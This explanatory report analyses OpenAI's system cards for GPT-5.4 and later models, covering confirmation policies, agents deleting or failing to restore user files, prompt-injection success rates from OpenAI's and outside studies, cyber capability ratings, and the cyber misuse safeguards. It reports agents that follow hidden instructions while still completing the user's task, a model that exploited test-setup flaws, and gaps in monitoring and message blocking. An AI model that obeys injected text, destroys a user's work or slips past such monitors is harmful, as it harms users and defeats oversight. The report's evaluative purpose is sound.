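OpenAI tested the model with a new version of its confirmation test. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 1.00 for both financial transactions and high-stakes communication, and 0.94 for confirmations in general. GPT-5.2 Thinking had the same scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly lower, at 0.99, 0.99 and 0.91. On this evidence, OpenAI made the policy adjustable without making the model less reliable.

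OpenAI rounds the scores to two decimals, so a score of 1.00 could still mean a failure rate of almost one in 200. The general score of 0.94 means about one failure in 17, and a long job may involve many such decisions. OpenAI did not publish the number of test cases or explain whether an unnecessary question counts as a failure. Elsewhere in the card, it includes unnecessary questions among the deceptive behaviours it tracks in ordinary chats.

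Because the policy is adjustable, OpenAI can correct a badly worded rule quickly. A company that pays hundreds of small bills could let the assistant pay known suppliers up to a limit and ask about everything else. This may be safer than having it ask every time, since people who have to approve everything tend to stop reading the requests. A hospital could instead require approval for steps that a general rule would allow.

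Custom policies are risky because the developer writes them, while the user suffers much of the harm from a mistake. OpenAI's launch post advertises them as a way to suit "different levels of risk tolerance", but users normally can't read the developer message to find out which level applies to them. The card does not include the text of the platform policy, specify whether a developer can switch off confirmation for payments, or provide scores for the model under a loosened policy. The perfect score on payments is therefore weak evidence about an app whose developer has relaxed the rules.

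A written policy also works only when the model follows it. The developer's program can enforce limits that don't depend on the model, and in the current edition of the guide, OpenAI tells developers to apply controls both there and in the model's instructions. One of the guide's sample programs lets the model fill in a visitor badge form but rejects any name except the one in the request. An accounting app could reject any payment to an account that isn't on a list of approved suppliers. Limits like these make a looser confirmation policy a reasonable trade-off, but without them users could be worse off than they were under the old fixed rule.

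### Deleting files and undoing changes

OpenAI's tests of data destruction come from its work on coding agents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run commands that permanently delete files. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt something destructive when they found edits the user had made during a task. So it trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

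For GPT-5.4, OpenAI added training on a harder problem: reversing the model's own changes after a long session without disturbing the user's. The last row in this table comes from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card:

| Model | Avoiding destructive actions | Perfect reversion | Preserving the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
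| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.86 for avoiding destructive actions, which means it failed about one time in seven. OpenAI called the score roughly on par with GPT-5.3-Codex's.

The other two scores are much lower. OpenAI does not define either measure precisely, but the names suggest what they mean for a user. If a user and the agent both edited a project folder, and the user then told the agent to undo all its changes, the agent would do so correctly less than one time in five on tasks as difficult as OpenAI's. The user's own work would survive only about half the time.

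If a reversion counts as perfect only when the user's work survives, then in about 35% of cases GPT-5.4 Thinking preserved that work but failed to reverse its own changes properly. GPT-5.5 mostly fixed that problem, but it was hardly any better at protecting the user's work, scoring 0.57.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.4 Thinking performs "much better than earlier models" here, which is true, but the earlier models performed very badly. GPT-5.3-Codex had the second-best score for avoiding destructive actions and the worst scores on the other two tests. A good score for avoiding destructive actions is therefore no reason to trust an agent with a clean-up job. OpenAI chose challenging sessions for the reversion test, so everyday failure rates are probably lower.

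*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of desktop agents, supports the same conclusion. The researchers put agents into a wrong state partway through a task and checked whether the agents would restore the earlier one. Agents rarely did so on their own, but their success rate rose more than tenfold when the researchers explicitly told them to return to a particular earlier state. Bang and colleagues also point out that a screen can look the same as before even though a hidden settings file has changed, so an agent that relies on screenshots may wrongly conclude that it has undone everything.

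By default, Codex runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no network access that blocks edits outside the current project. This protects the rest of the computer, but the user's unsaved or uncopied work is usually inside the project. A backup the agent cannot reach is safer than relying on the agent to undo its changes. Version control alone may not be enough, because OpenAI's list of dangerous commands includes some that discard uncommitted work or overwrite a shared history.

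### Prompt injection

In the invoice example, the sender might have hidden instructions in the PDF. OpenAI ran two tests of this kind of attack, both with hostile text in the output a tool returned to the model. One test covered connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as email, and the other covered function calls, the model's requests to tools that a developer supplies.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking resisted 99.8% of the attacks through connectors, up from 97.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. For attacks through function calls, the rate fell from 99.6% to 97.8%, after GPT-5.1 Thinking had scored 100%. OpenAI called the latest drop a slight regression and did not explain it, but the failure rate rose more than fivefold, from 0.4% to 2.2%. The drop matters most to developers who connect the model to their own tools.

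OpenAI acknowledges a more basic weakness in both tests. It took the test attacks from the same data it used for training, so the scores do not show how well the model can handle new attacks.

The card also has no prompt-injection test on live screens. A computer-using agent sees whatever a website displays, including adverts, comments and pop-ups, so anyone who can put text on the page can try to give it instructions. OpenAI recommends in its developer guide that the agent stop and alert the user when on-screen text looks suspicious, but the card has no figures on how often GPT-5.4 Thinking does this.

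In its April card, OpenAI kept the connector test but dropped the function-call test, so readers cannot tell whether GPT-5.5 reversed the decline on function calls. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on connectors, a failure rate of 3.7%, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The April card also leaves out the warning about training data.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI added results from tests with an automated attacker to the GPT-5.6 system card on 3 August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions in the chat. Indirect attacks, which are hidden in material such as emails and web pages, succeeded 3.77% of the time. An agent that reads other people's content is mainly exposed to indirect attacks.

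### Independent tests

Outside researchers have found much higher failure rates than OpenAI did. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models ordinary command-line tasks, such as fixing bugs and managing files, and planted hostile instructions in material the models were likely to read. An AI judge counted the attack as successful in 12.6% of GPT-5.4's 1,599 runs, while automatic checks for concrete damage, such as stolen files or altered credentials, put the figure at 19.6%.

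Attacks on GPT-5.4 probably succeeded in more than 12.6% of runs, because the AI judge tended to miss successful attacks when Nguyen and colleagues compared it with human reviewers. By either count, GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5, against which attacks succeeded in about 26% of runs.

GPT-5.4 explicitly refused in only 0.2% of the attacked runs and still completed the user's task in 87.8%, compared with 92.5% without an attack. A user could easily see the finished task and never learn that the agent had also followed the attacker's instructions.

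These rates depend on the program that connects the model to the computer. Nguyen and colleagues used a simple research program for the main test, then took 50 of the attacks that had worked against GPT-5.4 and tried them again in the command-line version of Codex. Only eight worked there. Some of that drop may be chance, since an attack that works once may fail the second time even in the same program. The researchers did not retry the attacks that had failed in the main test, so the result does not give an overall failure rate for Codex.

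Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, reported still higher attack success rates for agents built on models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They simulated services such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal across 14 areas of work. Indirect attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time against agents made with Google's ADK toolkit, and Claude Code, the most robust agent in the study, had an attack success rate above 25%. Chen and colleagues refined their attacks in advance against a stand-in agent, so these figures show what a well-prepared attacker could achieve and are too high to use as an estimate for everyday browsing.

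Across all the agents they tested, email and messaging were easier to exploit than payment services, where agents often ignored even obvious attacks. For the accounting assistant, that would make the inbox a more likely weak point than the bank's website.

Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 at the command line, not on live screens. The best evidence on live screens from around the time of the launch comes from a public competition that included computer-using agents, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). An attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and conceal it from the user. The 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them succeeded, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model.

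Developers can lower the risk by putting explicit warnings in the model's instructions, like the sample wording in OpenAI's guide. When Nguyen and colleagues added such warnings for five other models, on tasks where those models were especially vulnerable, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The developer's own program would still have to stop the remaining attacks, about one in seven.

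## Why is GPT-5.4 treated as High capability in cybersecurity?

OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High because it passed three tests that, in OpenAI's view, any model with High capability would pass. OpenAI has not shown that the model can carry out the attacks described in OpenAI's definition of High. The scores below come from the card's web version, and the exact figures for two of the tests are from the appendix that OpenAI added to it on 17 March.

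### From past attacks to three tests

OpenAI counts a model as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. A model could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems with fairly good defences, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in a real attack. The usual bottleneck in both cases is skilled labour, so a model that did the work could let a small group attack far more targets.

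OpenAI looks for these abilities indirectly. It analysed past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm by either route and found that each had demanded proficiency in three skills. It uses one benchmark for each skill:

| Skill | Benchmark | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering advanced exploits, which are ways of taking advantage of a flaw | Professional capture-the-flag challenges | 88.23% |
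| Automating an attack from start to finish in pursuit of a goal | Cyber Range | 73.33% (11 of 15 scenarios) |
| Operating consistently, which lets an attacker scale up the damage or avoid discovery | CVE-Bench | 86.27% |

Each of the three benchmarks has a canary threshold. If a model misses any of them, it appears to lack a skill that severe attacks have always needed, and OpenAI can rule out High capability. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed all three, so OpenAI could not rule out High capability and treats the model as High, although OpenAI writes that it "cannot be certain that it actually has these capabilities".

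OpenAI says that excelling on the benchmarks is "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. All three tests are easier than a real campaign against a defended target, so a model could do very well on them and still fail in practice. OpenAI also calls its results a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out abilities that its testers did not see.

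OpenAI has good reason to act on such uncertain evidence, because if it wrongly rated a model below High, it could release the model without the protections its own framework requires. Some security professionals will find GPT-5.4 more restrictive than necessary if the High rating is a false alarm.

The rule is less cautious about models with uneven skills. OpenAI's study of past incidents is a reason to think that a severe attack needs all three skills, but a human attacker could supply one of them. For example, a model might be excellent at finding flaws in operating systems but poor at moving through a network. It could miss the Cyber Range threshold, and so count as below High, while meeting the part of OpenAI's definition that concerns only finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The three thresholds alone would not catch such a model, but the Safety Advisory Group could, because it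 can weigh other evidence.

### Capture-the-flag challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system or takes apart a program to recover hidden text called the flag. OpenAI uses publicly available challenges that its in-house expert judged to need professional-level skills. They cover web applications, reverse engineering, attacks on running programs, cryptography and a miscellaneous category. Each solution must chain at least two steps and require more than copying a textbook example.

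The model gets a Linux computer with common hacking tools and tries each challenge 16 times. OpenAI reports the result as pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. Under the usual formula, a challenge that the model solved once in 16 attempts would count as 75% solved, and one that it solved twice would count as 95% solved. The score of 88.23% therefore shows roughly what share of the challenges the model can solve at all, but very little about how often it solves them.

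OpenAI also writes that it takes the figure "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt) but does not explain the phrase. If the phrase means choosing the best 12 of the 16 attempts, a single success would earn full credit.

A generous measure is reasonable for this skill because an attacker who finds a flaw once can keep using it until somebody fixes it. The larger problem is that the challenges cover only a small part of an attack. As OpenAI points out, they test isolated technical skills along a path scripted in advance. They leave out deceiving employees, adapting to a defender and working through messy real-world data.

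The challenges are public, so the model may also have seen some of the solutions in training. OpenAI does not list this among the test's limitations, but in September it raised the same problem with a different public benchmark, where a later model had recalled a known vulnerability from memory.

By March the test could barely distinguish between OpenAI's best models. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had matched GPT-5.2-Codex on it, even though the company rated only GPT-5.3-Codex High. In April OpenAI said GPT-5.5 had saturated the test and did not run it on GPT-5.5 Pro.

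### CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench is a public benchmark in which the model has to find and exploit real vulnerabilities in free and open-source web applications, inside a closed-off environment. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known security flaws.

OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because it had trouble making the others work on its infrastructure. It used the harder of the benchmark's two settings, in which the model gets a goal but no description of the flaw. It also withheld the applications' source code, so the model had to probe them from outside.

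OpenAI's experts consider these vulnerabilities relatively straightforward, so the challenges mainly test how reliably the model can exploit them. An unreliable attacker uses more resources for each success and gives defenders more chances to notice. OpenAI ran each challenge three times, for a total of 102 runs, and reported the average success rate. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 86.27%, which equals 88 successes.

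OpenAI did not publish results for individual challenges, so the average is only a rough guide to the model's consistency. The 14 failures could have fallen on 14 different challenges, leaving 20 of the 34 that the model solved every time, or on just five, leaving 29. The second pattern would be more useful to an attacker, who could learn which kinds of target to avoid.

The differences between models are also small. In February, OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, or 92 and 89 successful runs out of 102. It described the gap as a sign of greater consistency and a potential indicator of High capability, but a difference of three runs is weak evidence for that. Even if every run were independent, a score near 86% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points in either direction, which covers all three models' scores.

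CVE-Bench covers only web applications. Flaws in operating systems, especially in the kernel at their core, matter more for serious attacks, and OpenAI accepts that this makes the benchmark a limited measure of overall cyber risk.

### Cyber Range

OpenAI built Cyber Range to test whether a model can carry out a whole cyber operation. The model receives an abstract goal inside an emulated computer network. It must plan, exploit the kinds of weaknesses attackers would likely find in real networks, and chain them together to reach the goal. OpenAI added four of the 15 scenarios in February to test evading defences and attacking network infrastructure.

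All four GPT models in this table passed the same seven scenarios. On each of the other eight, either their results differed or all four failed. GPT-5.5's results come from the April card.

| Scenario | 5.2-Codex | 5.3-Codex | 5.4 Thinking | 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Exploitation (new) | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Financial Capital | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| HTTPS Oracle | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
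| Medium Command and Control | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Firewall Evasion (new) | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| EDR Evasion (new) | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Leaked Token | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| CA/DNS Hijacking (new) | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Seven other scenarios | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **Total passed** | **8 of 15** | **12 of 15** | **11 of 15** | **14 of 15** |

A pass means that the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a scenario has about a 19% chance (0.9^16) of failing all 16, so it passes about 81% of the time. With a 5% success rate, it would still pass about 56% of the time. The 11 passes therefore do not show whether GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeds nearly always or hardly ever.

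Failures are just as hard to interpret. A model that fails 16 times in a row could easily have a true success rate of 10%, and even 17% can't be ruled out at the usual 95% confidence level. OpenAI calls GPT-5.4 Thinking "a step down" from GPT-5.3-Codex on this test, but their results differ only on the Firewall Evasion scenario. If both models had a 10% success rate on that scenario, they would get different results about 30% of the time.

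Counting one success as a pass makes sense if the attacker has many possible victims, because a model that breaks into one network in ten would get into about ten of a hundred similar networks. It makes less sense if the attacker is interested in one particular company, because nine failed attempts for every success would give the company's defenders plenty of warning.

OpenAI notes that the emulated networks in Cyber Range have no defenders that would discover a model's attack and disrupt it. They also contain fewer distractions than a network people have used, which makes the right path easier to find. OpenAI's definition of High refers to automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, and OpenAI says these scenarios do not yet represent a hardened target.

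OpenAI gives GPT-5.2 Thinking a combined pass rate of 47%, which is seven passes out of 15 scenarios. OpenAI shows no results for that model on the four new scenarios, so the rate counts the missing results as failures. On the 11 scenarios with results for both models, GPT-5.2 Thinking passed seven and GPT-5.4 Thinking passed ten.

Leaked Token is the only scenario that GPT-5.2-Codex passed and GPT-5.4 Thinking failed. OpenAI had removed an unintended vulnerability from it after discovering the problem during GPT-5.2-Codex's release, so the older model may have faced an easier version. (The text of the February card credits the earlier success to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which contradicts its table.)

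The February tests had turned up two more mistakes in OpenAI's setup, and GPT-5.3-Codex exploited both to get around the intended route. OpenAI described these shortcuts as realistic tradecraft, which is fair, because real attackers look for such mistakes. Once OpenAI had fixed the mistakes, the model passed HTTPS Oracle in the intended way but failed EDR Evasion.

### Where the thresholds probably lie

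OpenAI gives no numbers for the canary thresholds in the text of either card. One clue is its statement that GPT-5.2-Codex "did not meet the level of operational consistency required for High".

On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex had 89 successful runs and GPT-5.4 Thinking had 88. GPT-5.2-Codex also matched GPT-5.3-Codex on the capture-the-flag challenges. If OpenAI applied the same thresholds to all three models, GPT-5.2-Codex can only have fallen short on Cyber Range, where it passed eight scenarios. The Cyber Range threshold would then be nine, ten or eleven passes.

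That would put GPT-5.4 Thinking at most two scenarios above the threshold, and perhaps exactly on it. The inference is weakened by OpenAI's statement that the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership also considered other evidence about the earlier models. But if it is right, only a few pass-or-fail results separated High from below High, and each could depend on one lucky attempt in 16.

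### Tests by outside specialists

Irregular, the outside security lab, tested a near-final version of GPT-5.4 Thinking at its highest reasoning setting, with up to 1,000 turns for each challenge. Its "atomic" challenges test individual skills, and its CyScenarioBench tests long operations in which the model has to plan, choose between branches, respect constraints and recover from errors. OpenAI published the scores for its GPT models in successive cards:

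| Irregular's test | 5.2 Thinking | 5.3-Codex | 5.4 Thinking | 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 100% | 86% | 88% | 98% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 80% | 72% | 73% | 92% |
| Evasion | 53% | 53% | 48% | 54% |
| CyScenarioBench challenges solved | 1 | 0 | 5 of 11 | 7 of 11 |

On the atomic challenges, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored close to GPT-5.3-Codex, and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored at least as high as either of them in every category. These scores are not enough to conclude that GPT-5.2 Thinking was more capable at hacking, because Irregular used only a subset of its challenges in each round and, according to OpenAI, ran GPT-5.3-Codex in the command-line version of Codex but GPT-5.2 Thinking in Irregular's own agent software. In the March round, GPT-5.4 Thinking solved all five hard atomic challenges, including the only one that GPT-5.2 Thinking had not solved,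 and 14 of the 17 medium ones.

The change is much clearer in the long scenarios, where GPT-5.4 Thinking solved five and GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none a month earlier. Part of the gap may come from the software again, because GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes gave up or asked for hints against its instructions, and Irregular then had to restart it. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's summary that the new model closely matches GPT-5.3-Codex. In OpenAI's own test of whole operations, GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly better.

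A scenario counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once. GPT-5.4 Thinking's success rate averaged 11% across all 11 scenarios, or about 24% on the five it solved if Irregular tried every scenario equally often. OpenAI gives the average as 9% in the April card and does not explain the change.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model finds and chains vulnerabilities quickly but struggles in operations that need sustained logical coherence and does worse when a task requires prompt decisions. Irregular concludes that the model's abilities carry over less well to real operations in which the attacker has to avoid detection. OpenAI's results are consistent with this, since the four Cyber Range scenarios that GPT-5.4 Thinking failed include EDR Evasion and Firewall Evasion.

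Irregular thinks the improvement matters most to moderately skilled attackers, while experts can get help with narrow, well-defined subtasks, especially in vulnerability research. It asks readers to treat the results as a measure of "assisted reasoning", not of the model's performance in a real attack. It also describes High as "a conservative deployment posture" that canary thresholds may trigger, which matches OpenAI's stated reasoning.

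In April, OpenAI published results for GPT-5.5, and some for GPT-5.4, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. On expert-level tasks testing narrow skills, GPT-5.4 succeeded within five attempts 71.4% of the time, with a margin of error of almost 20 points. It did not complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

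That simulation leaves out many of the defences of real networks, so GPT-5.4's failure is evidence that it could not automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. The failure is less relevant to the other way to qualify as High under OpenAI's definition, finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities, where the model did better in every test. The institute also found that performance kept improving up to its limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker using more tokens might have got further.

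### Why is GPT-5.4 mini below High?

OpenAI classified the smaller GPT-5.4 mini as below High, although its published scores are not far behind those of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It scored 81.32% on the capture-the-flag challenges, about seven percentage points below the larger model. On CVE-Bench it scored 83.33%, or 85 successful runs out of 102, three fewer than the larger model.

Under OpenAI's rule, GPT-5.4 mini should have missed at least one threshold. It is unlikely to have missed the one for CVE-Bench, since that threshold would have to fall within the three-run gap between its score and GPT-5.4's. It could have missed the one for the capture-the-flag challenges. Cyber Range seems the most likely, because it had separated OpenAI's earlier models far more clearly than the other two benchmarks, but the appendix has no Cyber Range result for GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI may not have needed that result,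 since missing any one threshold is enough to rule out High.

The appendix states only in general terms that the classification rests on OpenAI's Preparedness evaluations, without giving a reason specific to cybersecurity. By contrast, OpenAI spends several paragraphs explaining why the same model is below High in biology. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether OpenAI applied the cyber rule to GPT-5.4 mini in the same way as to GPT-5.4 Thinking.

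A missing explanation is more serious here than it would be for a High rating, because the framework requires no cyber safeguards below High. Smaller models also tend to be cheaper to run, so an attacker can afford more attempts. A model with a 5% success rate has about the same chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts (81%) as a model with a 10% success rate has in 16. A fair comparison of the two models would therefore include the cost per success as well as the number of scenarios passed. Irregular did report this cost for GPT-5.5, whose successes on CyScenarioBench cost 2.7 times less than GPT-5.4's.

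### How OpenAI rated its later models

OpenAI has not rated any later flagship model below High in the cards it published up to September 2026:

| Model | Date of classification | Cybersecurity rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | High |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | High |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 March 2026 | Below High |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | High, below Critical |
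| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | High, below Critical |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | High, below Critical |

With GPT-5.5, OpenAI began to present positive evidence of High capability. The model passed 14 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios. OpenAI also added a test in which the model searched for vulnerabilities in widely used, well-defended software for days at a time. GPT-5.5 found credible flaws but could not turn them into a complete working attack without help. OpenAI took this as important evidence that the model was High and as evidence that it was not Critical. Irregular thought that GPT-5.5 might remove some existing bottlenecks, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's definition of High. Irregular had not made that judgement about GPT-5.4 Thinking.

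By September, OpenAI had retired both CVE-Bench and its capture-the-flag set because recent models had saturated them (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Its specialists instead gave GPT-6 Astra a goal and the source code of real products, and supervised it without offering any ideas. The model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating-system kernel and built working attacks on both. The browser attack took 29 hours on a version that turned out to lack some protections, then another 12 hours on the official release.

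On this evidence, OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold. A model can also meet that threshold by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal. OpenAI's wording is firmer than anything it wrote about GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose rating was based on what OpenAI could not rule out. Outside testing of Astra had more mixed results. Irregular found that the model could attack real browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases through previously unknown flaws, but did not see it successfully attack a fully hardened target.

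The smaller models in the same family stayed at High. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol and that GPT-6 Luna did worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, separates the cybersecurity tests that inform the assessment of Critical capability from additional tests that are only informational.

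## What stops people from misusing its cyber abilities?

OpenAI trains GPT-5.4 Thinking to refuse harmful requests, runs an automated monitor over conversations about cybersecurity, and acts against accounts that the monitor flags too often. OpenAI also blocks individual messages from customers under Zero Data Retention (ZDR), whose data it does not keep. Security professionals can get wider access by proving who they are. The figures for GPT-5.4 Thinking come from the web version of its system card, but OpenAI's only test results for the monitor are in its February card for GPT-5.3-Codex.

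### What OpenAI is trying to prevent

OpenAI reused its threat model from GPT-5.3-Codex, whose February system card describes the main concern as long campaigns, in which a group combines several skills over time to spy, coerce, disrupt services or steal on a large scale. Such groups often build their own tools and adapt as they go, and a model could reduce the people, time or money they need. OpenAI's usage policies also forbid phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware, which it classes as conventional abuse, but it designed the High safeguards around the long campaigns.

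To apply this to individual requests, OpenAI sorts them into three main categories. The examples in the last column are illustrations:

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Legitimate or educational work that could plausibly help an attacker | Explaining how a published flaw works |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, vulnerability research by AI agents, large-scale scanning, or attack tools aimed at hardened systems, but no data theft, malware deployment or destruction | Writing a working exploit for that flaw |
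| Harmful actions | Help with unauthorised or destructive acts on other people's systems, such as stealing credentials or chaining exploits together | Using the exploit to break into another company's server |

"Dual use" means that the same help can serve attackers and defenders. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from someone who wants to exploit them.

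The categories describe single requests, but OpenAI writes that cyber risk is best assessed across whole operations. An attacker could split a campaign into steps that each look low-risk, so OpenAI also tracks what each account does over time.

### How the layers handle a request

A security engineer might ask GPT-5.4 Thinking for a working exploit for a recently published flaw to check that her company's patch works, and an attacker could send an identical request.

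The model's training determines its first response. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to comply fully with low-risk requests and to answer high-risk ones with a "safe completion", the most helpful answer it could give without the risky details. OpenAI says it wants GPT-5.4 Thinking to help as much as possible on dual-use topics but refuse certain operations, such as creating malware or stealing credentials. It also trained the model to avoid unnecessary refusals and excessive caveats. OpenAI doesn't say whether the safe-completion rule still applies to high-risk requests, so the engineer might get the exploit or only general advice on testing patches.

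A fast classifier also checks whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, the text goes to a slower reasoning monitor. This monitor is similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that classifies text according to a written policy. It identifies which of the three categories, if any, a reply belongs to, which determines whether the user may see it. Using two stages presumably saves money, since most conversations have nothing to do with hacking and don't need the slower model.

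The monitor's flags also count against the account. Once an account passes a threshold, OpenAI analyses its activity more closely, mostly automatically but sometimes with a human reviewer. OpenAI considers both the potential for misuse and the user's apparent intent. It can then warn the user, restrict access to the strongest cyber abilities, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds. The engineer's single request probably wouldn't reach one, but a month of similar work might.

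Many people use GPT-5.4 through another company's app, so banning that company could cut off thousands of innocent customers. To prevent this, the app's developer can attach a safety identifier to each user's traffic. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI's current guide for API customers, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation if it doesn't use identifiers, but if it does, OpenAI may instead cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. The guide refers to a seven-day limit on access, which customers can appeal before it ends.

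The engineer can avoid some of these obstacles by joining Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), which OpenAI launched with GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Companies can request access for a whole team, and individuals verify their identity online. According to the software developer Willison (2026), individuals do this by submitting a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processes. The programme covers work such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), taking malware apart and investigating how attackers evade detection. It doesn't permit harmful actions, and members who keep asking for them can lose their access.

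None of these layers would stop someone who stole the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and ran a private copy. OpenAI protects the weights with access controls, limits on outgoing data and monitoring, but the card has no test results for those protections.

### From switching models to blocking messages

With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had looked mainly for suspicious users. When its monitors detected signs of risky activity, they rerouted the user's requests to GPT-5.2, a model below High in cybersecurity. Affected developers could regain the stronger model by joining TAC, according to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's guide for Codex users. Fortune (2026) reported that at that launch OpenAI also withheld full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale.

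Rerouting could confuse honest users. A developer who triggered the monitors by mistake got a weaker model, and at first only a test version of the Codex command-line tool showed a notice. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" that locked people out. One complaint doesn't show how often this happened. OpenAI expected rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no figure.

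With GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI began blocking individual messages when its classifiers indicate a high risk of harmful intent, instead of switching the user to another model. A user who triggers a false alarm loses one answer but can carry on with the same model. OpenAI had already told Codex users that it planned to move from checking accounts to checking requests in most cases.

OpenAI calls the new blocks "asynchronous", which probably means the check runs while the reply is being sent. According to the current API guide, a customer who receives a reply piece by piece may get the error partway through, which supports this reading. Part of a dangerous answer could therefore arrive before the block.

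Whether OpenAI uses the blocks depends on the customer and on the "surface", its word for a product or route through which people reach the model. The main distinction is whether the customer is on ZDR. This is how the March rules appear to work:

| Safeguard | ZDR, not enrolled in TAC | Other surfaces | Enrolled in TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blocks on single messages | Yes, for high-risk content | No; OpenAI monitors use and acts afterwards | No for high-risk dual use; unclear for harmful actions under ZDR |
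| Account thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | No | In certain cases | In certain cases, but not under ZDR |
| Ban on malicious use | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On most surfaces, OpenAI can review a suspicious conversation later, in context, and decide what to do about the account. Under zero data retention (ZDR), it doesn't keep the conversation, so it has to act while the message is passing through its systems. It can still count how often a customer triggers the classifiers, presumably because that doesn't require keeping the text.

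On surfaces without message blocks, an attacker who gets past the refusal training can receive the answer before OpenAI can act. A later ban would still hamper a long campaign, but the attacker would keep any working exploit they had already obtained.

OpenAI has the fewest ways to stop misuse by customers who are enrolled in Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) and also have zero data retention (ZDR). It blocks high-risk content only for ZDR users who have not enrolled in TAC, and nobody can read an enrolled ZDR user's conversations afterwards. For enrolled ZDR users, OpenAI relies mainly on the identity check, refusal training and automated flag counts. In April, OpenAI warned that access to its more permissive models might come with limits on ZDR.

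### How well do the refusals and the monitor work?

OpenAI tested refusals on two sets of difficult cases. On real user conversations with identifying details removed, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.978 on not_unsafe, up from 0.966 for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 0.866 for GPT-5.1 Thinking. On synthetic conversations, which OpenAI created to cover situations that rarely occur in real use, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.987, down from 0.993 for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

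The failure rate on synthetic data nearly doubled, from 0.7% to 1.3%, a decline in performance that OpenAI describes as slight and within an acceptable range. The rate on real conversations fell from 3.4% to 2.2%. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases, so either change could be partly chance. Because not_unsafe counts only unsafe replies, the scores don't measure whether the training against unnecessary refusals worked.

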